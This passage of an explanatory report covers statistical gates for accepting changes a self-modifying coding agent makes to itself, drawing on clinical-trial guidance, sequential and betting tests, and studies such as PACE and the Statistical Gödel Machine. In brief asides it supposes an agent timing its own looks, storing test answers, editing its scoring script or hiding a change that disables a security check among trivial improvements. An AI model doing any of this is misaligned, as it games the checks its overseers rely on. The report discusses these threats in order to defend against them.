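The draft is less strict about following the planned rule exactly. Suppose a trial plans to continue with whichever of two doses works better, and both work equally well, but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. E20 generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the sponsor then departs from the rule. If a method depends on strict adherence, the protocol should say so. The FDA's 2019 guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, uses firmer language and asks for the specific algorithm that governs each adaptation. According to GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*,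 the guidance also asks sponsors to keep investigators from learning of those changes as far as possible.

When no formula gives a design's error rate or power, sponsors can estimate them by simulating thousands of trials under different assumptions, including one in which the treatment does nothing, and counting the wrong conclusions. E20 calls for a range of plausible scenarios and a comparison with a simpler, well-understood design. It also recommends looking beyond averages, because a design with a reasonable average sample size may occasionally need a very large trial.

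Simulating the coding agent's protocol would show that the power to detect a four-point gain with 2,200 tasks falls from about 82% to 55% if the candidate and incumbent get different results on 30% of tasks rather than 20%. E20 suggests that a sponsor can address this kind of problem by adjusting the sample size using blinded data, which do not show how each arm is doing. For the agent, a program can count how many of the first 700 tasks gave different results, without revealing which version did better on them, and extend the test to 3,200 tasks if there are too many. This doesn't favour either version, because the number of disagreements does not show which one is better.

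E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. FDA had issued it in September 2025 with the label "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), which reports on the ICH Assembly in early June, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. The next Assembly was due on 17 and 18 November 2026.

Industry groups welcomed a common standard but objected to the work it would create. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 sets of comments. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the drug industry federation EFPIA argues that "sponsors should not be constantly challenged to justify adaptive designs". It points out that trials without interim analyses carry a risk too, because researchers may learn only at the end that they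 should have stopped long before. EFPIA sees little use in extra simulations for well-understood designs, such as trials with a few planned interim analyses. ACRO, an association of research organisations, wants the effort to match the scale of the adaptation, partly because smaller companies would struggle to compare many possible designs.

EFPIA also thinks E20 is too loose in letting the planned rule be only "anticipated", which leaves it unclear whether a sponsor has specified a design or only a range of options. Methods that stay valid under any departure from the rule may also be so cautious that the trial loses the efficiency it was meant to gain.

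These objections are weaker for the coding agent. Its developer can write and simulate one protocol and use it for 100 tests, so the work per decision is small. A program can also follow a rule exactly, which allows more efficient methods than those designed for committees that may depart from it. ACRO's argument for proportion still applies, since a one-line prompt edit on a personal project does not need a simulation study.

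### Predetermined change control plans

In medicine, a developer can already get permission for changes to an AI system before making them. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device must submit it for review again. This requirement suits hardware better than software that could improve with every batch of new data.

In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed predetermined change control plans for machine-learning software. The manufacturer would describe what it intended to change and how it would control the risks. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes without another review. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

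A plan under this guidance has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

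For example, a plan for software that finds lung nodules might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. The protocol would specify how many new images the test needs and how many nodules the updated software may miss. If an update did not meet these requirements, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was one early device with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its January 2021 action plan for medical AI, the agency singled out the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

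Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the lung software could not start diagnosing heart disease. The FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a significant change to the plan itself usually needs a new review. By law, a manufacturer seeking clearance by comparison with an existing device may use only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under that device's plan.

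That last rule would help with self-modification, because it keeps the original version as a reference however many updates follow. The requirement to list specific changes is harder to apply. The coding agent's proposer generates changes as it goes, so nobody can describe all 100 on day 1. The developer could instead describe permitted classes of change, such as prompt edits of up to 200 words or new tools without network access, and attach a test to each class. These classes probably would not be specific enough for the FDA, especially if one of them allowed changes to almost anything the agent does.

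### The European rule

The EU's AI Act deals with the same problem for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements as it changes.

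The European exception resembles an FDA plan, but it is less detailed and often involves less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before it can be used. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess themselves, although medical devices still need an outside assessment where existing law requires one. The Act also sets no statistical standard for accepting a predetermined change. A provider could describe a change in advance, test it badly and still argue that it was predetermined, though the system would still have to meet the Act's accuracy and safety requirements.

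These rules usually wouldn't apply to a general coding agent, but they could apply if the agent modified a hiring system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they were to apply from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

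## Testing one change while results come in

The coding agent's protocol accepts a candidate only after all 2,200 tasks, even if the candidate is far ahead after 500. Accepting it sooner would save computing, but a gate that repeats an ordinary test as results come in accepts too many useless changes. Two families of statistical tests avoid this problem. Group sequential designs check the results a few times against stricter thresholds, and anytime-valid tests allow a check after every task.

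The coding agent's figures are again hypothetical. They use a 2.5% or 5% chance of accepting a useless candidate, much higher than the protocol's 0.05%, to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Five planned looks

Suppose the gate looks at the results after every 40 discordant pairs, up to 200, which takes about 1,000 tasks to reach. At each look it calculates a z-score, which is the candidate's lead in wins divided by the square root of the number of discordant pairs so far. At any single look, a useless candidate has about a 2.5% chance of a z-score above 1.96. Keeping the total chance across all five looks at 2.5% requires higher thresholds.

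| Discordant pairs so far | Pocock z-score | Wins needed | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.413 | 29 | 4.562 | 35 |
| 80 | 2.413 | 52 | 3.226 | 55 |
| 120 | 2.413 | 74 | 2.634 | 75 |
| 160 | 2.413 | 96 | 2.281 | 95 |
| 200 | 2.413 | 118 | 2.040 | 115 |

The z-scores come from *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides. The wins for the coding agent are exact counts, because z-scores are slightly unreliable in small samples. For example, 28 wins in 40 pairs give a z-score of 2.53, but a useless candidate does at least that well 0.83% of the time, just over the Pocock limit of 0.79%.

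The Pocock boundary uses the same z-score at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and falls at later looks. For discordant pairs, it amounts to accepting the candidate if it leads by 30. That lead is overwhelming after 40 pairs, but after 200 it is no more than a test with a single look would require.

O'Brien-Fleming looks therefore require few extra patients. In one example from the slides, a trial with 90% power needs 165 patients per arm if nobody looks early. With four analyses, it needs 168 per arm under an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary and 195 under a Pocock-type boundary. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

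An older method, Haybittle-Peto, requires a z-score of 3 at every early look and the usual 1.96 at the end. Oddly, a candidate that leads by 36 after 160 pairs would not pass, but it would pass if its lead slipped to 30 by the final look at 200 pairs. Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the required z-score falls as steeply as it can without letting a candidate that missed the boundary at one look pass later with a smaller lead.

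Early acceptance also exaggerates the gain. A candidate that passes at the first O'Brien-Fleming look leads by at least 30 tasks out of about 200, so the recorded gain is at least 15 points, even if the true gain is four.

### Looks at irregular times

These boundaries assume that equal amounts of data arrive between looks. In *Interim Analysis*, DeMets and Lan (1994) describe a trial in which that assumption failed. The trial compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had had a heart attack, and its monitoring board planned seven meetings with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth, the z-score was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. It was also unclear which threshold would have applied if the board had called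 an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets responded with error spending. The researchers decide in advance how much of the permitted error they may have used by each stage of data collection, and calculate the threshold when a look takes place. If t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, a common choice for a total error of 2.5% is

error spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The function spends almost nothing early on and reaches 2.5% when t is 1.

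The University of Washington slides give an example of a trial with 200 planned deaths, analyzed after 58, 110 and 200 deaths. The same thresholds would apply to a gate that planned for 200 discordant pairs. After 58 pairs, the gate could have spent a false-positive probability of 0.003%, so the candidate would need a z-score of 4.00, or 45 wins. After 110 pairs, the total spent would be 0.25%, and the candidate would need a z-score of 2.81, or 71 wins. After all 200 pairs, it would need 1.97, or 115 wins.

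The number of looks need not be fixed in advance, but their timing should not depend on the results. DeMets and Lan report that, with the common spending functions, even more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend barely changes the error rate. However, someone who deliberately chose the worst possible times could double the error rate. A self-modifying system that controlled its own schedule might find such times by trial and error, so a fixed rule, such as one look every 200 tasks, is safer.

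### Betting on discordant pairs

An anytime-valid test does not need a schedule. It works like a series of bets in which the gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before seeing the result of each discordant pair, the gate bets a fraction λ of its current wealth that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. After W wins and L losses,

wealth = (1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L.

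The wealth doesn't change on tasks where both versions succeed or both fail. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false acceptance. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. If the gate bets half its wealth each time, seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and an eighth to 25.6, so the candidate passes. If the candidate loses the first pair, it then needs ten straight wins to pass.

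Statisticians call this running wealth an e-process. It limits the error because fair bets yield no profit on average, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. Suppose a useless candidate, for which the bets are fair, could reach a wealth of 20 more than 5% of the time. A gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 20 would then finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible. Jean Ville proved the general result, Ville's inequality, in 1939. The limit also holds for a harmful candidate, because the bets are then worse than fair.

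The argument depends on two conditions. The gate must set each bet before the result is known, and a useless candidate must have no more than an even chance of winning each pair, whatever the earlier results were. A candidate that contains stored answers to the test tasks breaks the second condition.

### The size of the bet

The size of the bet does not affect the error limit, but it has a large effect on power. If the candidate wins a share p of discordant pairs, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

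p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

per pair. Dividing ln(1/α) by this growth rate gives a rough estimate of how many pairs the test needs. The table assumes an α of 5% and discordant pairs on 20% of tasks.

| Share of pairs won | True gain | Bet | Pairs needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 points | One half | about 40 | 200 |
| 70% | 8 points | One fifth | about 49 | 245 |
| 60% | 4 points | One half | wealth tends to shrink | no estimate |
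| 60% | 4 points | One fifth | about 149 | 745 |

Betting half the wealth on each pair suits a candidate that wins 70% of pairs, but with a candidate that wins 60%, the wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per pair because each loss more than cancels a win. A little under half of such candidates would still pass because of a lucky start, and extra tasks would hardly help the others.

The gate should therefore size its bets for the smallest gain that matters. Growth is fastest when λ equals that gain divided by the share of discordant pairs, which for the coding agent is 0.04/0.2, or one fifth. If the change is better than that, the smaller bets require only a few more pairs, about 49 instead of 40 in the table.

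Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, measured the effect of bet size by simulating a trial in which a treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. With 200 patients per arm, the test had 72% power at a bet size of 0.31, which maximised growth. Power fell to 59% with bets of 0.5 and to 12% with bets of 0.1.

These task counts are growth-rate estimates and ignore random variation. By a rough calculation, about 60% of changes that add four points would pass within 149 pairs. For 80% power, the gate would have to allow about 220 pairs, or 1,100 tasks. A test that checked the results only once, at the end, would need about 770 tasks.

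A developer who is unsure which bet size to use can divide the starting wealth between two, because the sum of the two accounts obeys the same limit. This requires a modest amount of extra data. If half the wealth follows the best bet for a four-point gain, that half has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 34 more pairs.

### PACE

PACE, the acceptance test that ZayxShawn published in June 2026, applies this method to agents that change their own prompts. It uses an α of 5% and bets of one half. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the main tasks were school arithmetic problems. Every acceptance decision used the same 40 development tasks. A separate set of 120 audit tasks, which played no part in those decisions, tested whether each accepted change had helped.

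The experiments had two settings. In the controlled setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was one large, known improvement among many doubtful edits. In the stochastic setting, no large improvement was available, and the agents' answers varied randomly between attempts.

| Setting and model | Changes accepted per run, greedy | False share, greedy | Changes accepted per run, PACE | Accuracy change in points, greedy / PACE |
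|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 / +57 |
| Controlled, 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 / +74 |
| Stochastic, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 / 0 |
| Stochastic, 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 / −1 |
| Stochastic, 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 / 0 |

In the controlled setting, PACE accepted the planted improvement in every run and no other change. It also scored fewer development problems than the greedy rule (1,712 against 2,080 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model) because it stopped each test once the evidence was strong enough. The 20-point advantage with the 3-billion-parameter model is less certain, since the greedy rule's results varied widely between runs. Experiments on a second arithmetic benchmark and on science questions showed a similar pattern.

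The evidence against the greedy rule is convincing, but the evidence for PACE is weaker. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also accepted only the planted improvement in the controlled setting, and it accepted fewer than one change per run in the stochastic setting. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from requiring real evidence before accepting a change. The planted improvement was also very large. ZayxShawn tested a milder harmful instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points. PACE then gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained all 18, although 17% of the changes the greedy rule accepted were harmful.

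PACE would miss most gains of the size that matters for the coding agent. With bets of one half, a candidate needs at least eight wins to be accepted, and 40 tasks would produce only about eight discordant pairs. A change with a true gain of four points would win all eight less than 2% of the time. PACE's near-zero acceptance rate in the stochastic setting is therefore weak evidence of whether it can detect ordinary improvements.

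The samples were also small, with five random seeds per model for the controlled results and three for the stochastic ones. Even when all five acceptances are correct, the underlying share of false acceptances could be as high as 45%. The audit was imprecise as well. If two versions differ on 20% of tasks, chance typically moves the result on 120 tasks by about four percentage points, so some changes labelled false may have been small improvements.

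All the changes were prompt edits suggested by a single proposer. The theory also has two gaps. PACE limits the error for each candidate, not for a whole run, and the proof assumes that each candidate's results are a fresh series of fair bets, although the gate reused its 40 tasks in every round. ZayxShawn acknowledges both gaps and treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question.

### Stopping when a change looks hopeless

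A test can also stop early for futility, when the candidate is unlikely to prove useful. Stopping for futility matters more for the coding agent than early acceptance, because most of its candidates may be useless. Without such a rule, a betting test with a limit of 1,100 tasks would use about 640 on average for a change that adds four points, but nearly always the full 1,100 for a useless one. If ten of 100 changes were real improvements, testing all 100 would take about 105,000 tasks, compared with 77,000 for single-look tests of 770 tasks each.

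The gate can fix this by making a second series of bets against the candidate. These bets test the hypothesis that the candidate wins at least 60% of discordant pairs. Each loss multiplies the second account by 1.25 and each win by 0.83. If the gate stops when this account reaches 10, it has at most a 10% chance of ever stopping a change that good. Stopping a useless change would take about 113 discordant pairs, or 565 tasks, by the growth-rate estimate.

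Sokolova and Sokolov tested a similar method on simulated trials in which the treatment added three percentage points and doctors cared only about gains of ten or more. Betting against a ten-point gain stopped 53.5% of the trials early. Their other method stopped a trial only when a range of plausible effects, valid at every look at the data, lay entirely below ten points, and it stopped 14.2% early. The comparison somewhat favors the betting method, which allowed a 10% error, while the range method allowed 5%.

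Group sequential designs can also include futility boundaries. According to *Adaptive designs in critical care trials*, statisticians usually calculate them by spending the permitted chance of missing a real effect, much as Lan and DeMets spend the chance of a false positive. The choice of boundary can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a myeloma trial using hazard ratios, where a ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. At the second look, an O'Brien-Fleming type of design would have continued because the ratio was 0.87, just below its futility limit of 0.88. A Pocock type would have stopped after 335 events because the ratio was 0.88, above its limit of 0.85.

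A self-modifying system can use a fairly loose futility rule. If the gate wrongly drops a good prompt edit, the proposer may suggest something similar next week, whereas a drug that fails its main trial may never get another trial.

### Choosing between the two families

When looks at the data are planned, group sequential tests usually have more power than betting tests. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial with a 15-point effect, an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary had 87% power with five looks, and the betting test had 69%. With 20 looks, power was 86% and 72%. The betting test was also stricter than necessary, with a false positive rate of about 1% when 2.5% was allowed. The gap in power was larger for small effects. With a ten-point effect, the same starting response rate and five looks, the group sequential test had 55% power and the betting test had 26%.

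Under the coding agent's protocol, with 2,200 tasks and a 0.05% error allowance, betting one fifth of the wealth would give about 70% power to detect a four-point gain, compared with 82% for a single test at the end. But half of the changes with a four-point gain would pass within about 1,700 tasks, and a ten-point gain would need only about 470. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) also found that an anytime-valid test was much faster than a fixed one when the true effect was larger than planned.

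Part of the power loss may be avoidable. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned maximum sample. At each look, they calculate how likely that test would be to succeed if the remaining data contained no real effect, and they stop if this probability passes a threshold set by simulation. In one example, their method used 2% more data than the ordinary test and had a power of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary test and 0.44 for a typical e-process. Their test needs a maximum sample size in advance, though, so it suits a gate with a fixed budget better than one where testing may be extended.

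The betting test has no such maximum. If a candidate's wealth is 12 when the planned tasks run out, the developer can add 200 more tasks. Extending an ordinary test in this way would invalidate it.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that the two approaches in its title are formally equivalent. Adaptive designs aim to use the whole error allowance, while e-values usually leave some unused so that testing can continue. A gate can switch between them partway through a test. Suppose the wealth has reached 4 and computing time is short. A useless candidate reaches 4 at most 25% of the time, so the gate can finish with one ordinary test on new tasks at a 20% error level and keep the total error rate within 5%.

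Netflix uses anytime-valid tests where it needs to detect problems quickly. Before releasing new software to everyone, it runs a canary test, in which a small random group of devices gets the new version and the company compares their performance with that of similar devices on the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) introduced tests that monitor these results continuously while limiting false alarms. Lindon explained in a 2026 article that checking only at a few planned times would be too slow, because the data arrive in real time and every minute of a bad release harms users.

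A canary test looks for harm and lets the release go ahead if it finds none. Its error limit restricts how often the test stops a good release by mistake, but not how often it lets a bad one through. A developer could use a canary test after the gate has accepted a change, but not in place of the gate.

Lindon also recommends these methods for AI agents that run their own experiments, since agents readily repeat human mistakes such as peeking at results and reporting only successes. However, a guarantee about fair bets does not help if the agent has seen the test tasks or can edit the script that scores them, so Lindon's claim that "formal statistical guarantees are the only protection available" is too strong.

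For the coding agent, a group sequential test with a few O'Brien-Fleming looks and a futility rule is probably the better default, because the gains are small and a program can run the tasks in batches of any size. Betting makes more sense when results arrive irregularly, when the developer may want to extend a test, or when a change might be far better than expected.

### Audits with a few dozen cases

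Betting can also give firm answers from very small samples if the problem is large and the tester knows where to look. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor testing an AI system for a serious weak spot, defined as a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which accuracy falls below a set level. Practitioners often check only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on earlier results, which makes an ordinary significance test invalid.

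Their auditor bets that the system will fail on the next case. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that accuracy in a suspicious group is only 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each right answer by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If the true accuracy in that group is 58%, the wealth would reach 20 after about 18 cases. Testing the coding agent took hundreds of tasks because the difference to detect was four points, compared with 25 here.

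The researchers first tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by simulating systems with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where to look could confirm the weakness in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find it needed more cases, but they did much better than those who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance.

The second test used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

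Passing a system takes longer than failing it. One weak group is enough to fail it, but an auditor who has found none so far might still find one on the next case. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of cases before a system can pass. They prove that any test that could pass a system sooner would have no more power than its error rate, making it no better than a random guess.

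A gate could use such an audit to reject a candidate after a few dozen well-chosen tasks, but a pass is only as reliable as the auditor. In the GPQA experiment, auditors following a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with the planted weakness.

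## Limiting errors over hundreds of changes

A test with a 5% chance of accepting any one useless change will accept about five in every hundred of them. A developer can limit errors on each candidate change, over the whole run, or among the changes the gate accepts. These limits differ in strictness and in what the developer gives up to meet them. The coding agent's figures are again hypothetical.

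### What a gate can promise

A per-candidate limit caps the probability of accepting any one useless change. PACE, the betting test for prompt edits, provides this kind of limit. Under such a limit, the expected number of false acceptances can still grow for as long as the run continues.

The protocol's 5% error budget limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false acceptance in the whole run.

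A limit on the false discovery rate caps the expected share of accepted changes that are useless. If the limit is 10% and the gate accepts 20 changes, about two of them may be useless. The limit holds on average over many runs, so a single run can do worse. A run with no acceptances counts as a share of zero. If every candidate is useless, any acceptance makes the share 100%, so a 10% limit means at most a 10% chance of accepting anything.

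The right limit depends on how much damage a false acceptance can do. A per-candidate limit suits small changes that are easy to undo, such as the wording of a prompt in a personal project. A familywise limit suits changes where one false acceptance can do lasting damage, such as new weights or a new procedure for generating later changes. A familywise limit does not replace the protocol's separate safety checks.

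A false discovery limit suits a system that accepts many small, separate changes, such as additions to a library of stored procedures. If a tenth of the library is useless, the agent wastes some memory and computing time. The limit is a poor fit when one bad item can ruin the rest, because it counts all false acceptances equally. A proposer can also keep the proportion of false acceptances low by submitting easy improvements along with a bad change. If the gate accepts 19 trivial but real improvements and one change that disables a security check, only 5% of the acceptances are false.

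### The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain when developers can measure a system's performance only through noisy tests. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and a familywise error budget, δ.

Before each test, the gate sets aside part of the budget. Let αₖ be the allowance for attempt k. The guarantee has two conditions:

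- If candidate k is no better than the incumbent, the gate accepts it with probability at most αₖ, given everything that happened before the test.
- The allowances for all attempts add up to no more than δ.

The probability of ever making a false acceptance is then at most δ.

Attempt k produces a false acceptance with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier in the run. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false acceptance during the run is at most the sum of the αₖ, which is at most δ. By the same argument, the expected number of false acceptances is also at most δ.

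The attempts do not have to be independent. The candidate on day 40 can depend on every earlier acceptance and rejection, as it does in a self-modifying system, as long as its test is still valid given that history. If stored answers make the test invalid, no division of the budget can make it valid again.

If the score and the mix of tasks stay the same, and the system changes only when the gate accepts a candidate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the incumbent never gets worse. This guarantee does not imply that the system improves, since a gate that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

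Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a related result that gives a minimum for the total improvement. Their gate calculates a minimum gain for each change it accepts. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, the total improvement is at least the sum of those minimum gains, with at least 95% probability. For example, ten accepted changes with a minimum gain of one point each would give a total improvement of at least ten points, with the same probability.

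### Dividing the budget

The coding agent's protocol divides the budget equally among its 100 attempts. For a run with no planned end, Wu and colleagues suggest

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The total of the allowances approaches δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum. The first attempt receives half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The first ten attempts use 91% of it.

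If the maximum number of attempts in a run, K, is known, another option is a harmonic split, which makes αₖ proportional to 1/k and favours early attempts less strongly.

The table shows roughly how many tasks the coding agent's betting test needs under each option, with δ at 5%. The candidate wins 60% of discordant pairs, which make up 20% of tasks, and the gate bets one fifth of its wealth. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.004 per task and must reach ln(1/αₖ).

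| Attempt | Equal split over 100 | Harmonic split over 100 | δ/[k(k + 1)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,890 | 1,150 | 920 |
| 10 | 1,890 | 1,720 | 1,910 |
| 100 | 1,890 | 2,300 | 3,030 |
| 1,000 | no budget left | no budget left | 4,170 |

The number of tasks each test needs grows slowly as its error allowance shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. Under the open-ended schedule, each doubling of the attempt number adds only about 340 tasks. Cutting the whole budget from 5% to 1% would add about 400 tasks to each test. A developer who knows there will be 100 attempts should split the budget equally among them, because the open-ended schedule averages about 2,560 tasks per attempt over the first 100, a third more than the equal split.

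Abandoned attempts also count under any of these schedules. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers how to monitor systems that retrieve documents for a language model, applies the same rule to statistical certificates that the system computes and then discards.

Screening on development tasks does not use the budget, so it can keep the attempt number low. If ten of the 100 changes are real improvements, and screening removes 56% of the useless ones and 13% of the good ones, as in the earlier example, about 48 candidates would reach the final test. The last would need about 2,670 tasks instead of 3,030.

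### When the tests are too small

A gate that can run only 200 tasks per test will accept almost no changes under these limits. Those tasks would produce about 40 discordant pairs. With the allowed error split equally, an ordinary test with a single analysis of the results would require 31 wins out of 40, a measured gain of 11 points. A change with a true gain of four points would reach that threshold less than 2% of the time.

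The betting test is even more restrictive. If the gate bets one fifth of its wealth on each pair and the candidate wins all 40, the wealth reaches about 1,470. The open-ended schedule requires 1,800 at attempt 9, so no candidate could pass from then on.

Statisticians call this loss of power alpha-death. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of it. If the allowances have a finite total and there is a fixed limit on the strength of evidence any one test can give for a candidate, the expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run. For tests with 512 yes-or-no observations, the bound on that number is δ × 2⁵¹², which is too large to indicate when progress would end. In practice, later tests need more tasks to keep their power. Starting again with a new budget would also restore power, but the original limit would no longer cover the whole run.

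Progress can also stall because the agent is already good. The rule that Cai and colleagues analyse compares gains on tasks that the incumbent failed with possible losses on tasks that it solved, and it counts the largest permitted change on the solved tasks entirely as loss. If this permitted change is five points and measurement error adds three more, the rule cannot approve anything on pass-or-fail tasks once the agent's success rate reaches about 92%. Cai and colleagues also give an alternative rule that estimates each candidate's own losses and can approve improvements above that success rate. Even so, the possible gains shrink as an agent approaches a perfect score, and smaller gains take more tasks to confirm.

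### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a numerical problem for which they knew the true value of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each curve into intervals, and its score was the share of estimates within a set tolerance. Each proposal changed the number of intervals. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule. Every rule that accepted any proposals first screened each proposal on eight tasks.

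| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit per candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% limit per run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirming each change with a proper test prevented the false acceptances, which all occurred in runs with at least one harmful change. But it raised the final score by only two points and took about nine times as many tasks. The familywise limit required more tasks than the per-candidate limit and had no added benefit. With a stricter tolerance for the estimates, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two rules.

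The two limits differed more clearly in a second set of simulations. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs had a false acceptance under the per-candidate limit, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the familywise limit. At least 98.7% of the difference came from runs that accepted useless changes but no harmful ones. Under the per-candidate limit, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

With the familywise limit, the gate also rejected more good changes. When the best changes won 62.5% of comparisons with the incumbent, the gate accepted 5.0 good changes per run instead of 5.4. When they won only 55%, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3, and the limit reduced the total improvement by about three quarters.

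A better test could have recovered only part of this loss. Each test had at most 512 comparisons. For a change that won 55% of them, the gate had 29% power at a 5% allowance but less than 5% at the tenth attempt's allowance. Wu and colleagues calculated that the best possible test with the same data would have had about 15% power at the tenth attempt and 4% at the fortieth.

The third experiment used real training. The researchers trained a small image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then trained three copies further at different learning rates and chose the copy with the best development score. The gate compared this copy with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of nearly 50,000 images.

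On the first attempt, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954. The gate accepted the candidate, and the next three copies started from that version. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in the final test it alone was right on 401 draws and its parent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 separate images, the accepted version scored 77.4%, compared with 65.4% for the original, and the rejected candidate scored 0.04 points higher than its parent.

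Each final test took about half a minute, while training the three copies took over an hour. Confirmation takes much longer for a coding agent, which may work for minutes on each task.

This experiment shows that the procedure works in practice, but it provides little evidence about error rates, because it was a single run with two attempts. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. Wu and colleagues no longer count several of their earlier training results as confirmed improvements, because the error bounds in their graphs did not support that conclusion.

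### TRUST and the share of false acceptances

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that familywise limits block too many good changes. Their gate, TRUST, limits what they call the false evolution rate. This is the expected value of

(accepted changes that lose at least ε) / (all accepted changes),

where ε is the tolerated loss and the ratio is zero if the gate accepts nothing. It is a false discovery rate with a noninferiority margin.

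The gate starts with a budget q, which was 30% in the main experiments. Over 30 rounds, it allocates one percentage point to each round by default. A test's allowance is its round's allocation multiplied by one plus the number of changes accepted so far, so the first test has an allowance of 1%, and a test after four acceptances has 5%.

This is because one mistake is a smaller share of the total when the gate has accepted more changes. If the gate has already accepted four changes, a false fifth one makes up at most a fifth of the final total. A 5% chance of accepting it therefore raises the expected false share by at most one percentage point, which is exactly the amount the gate allots to that round. The amounts for all rounds add up to at most q.

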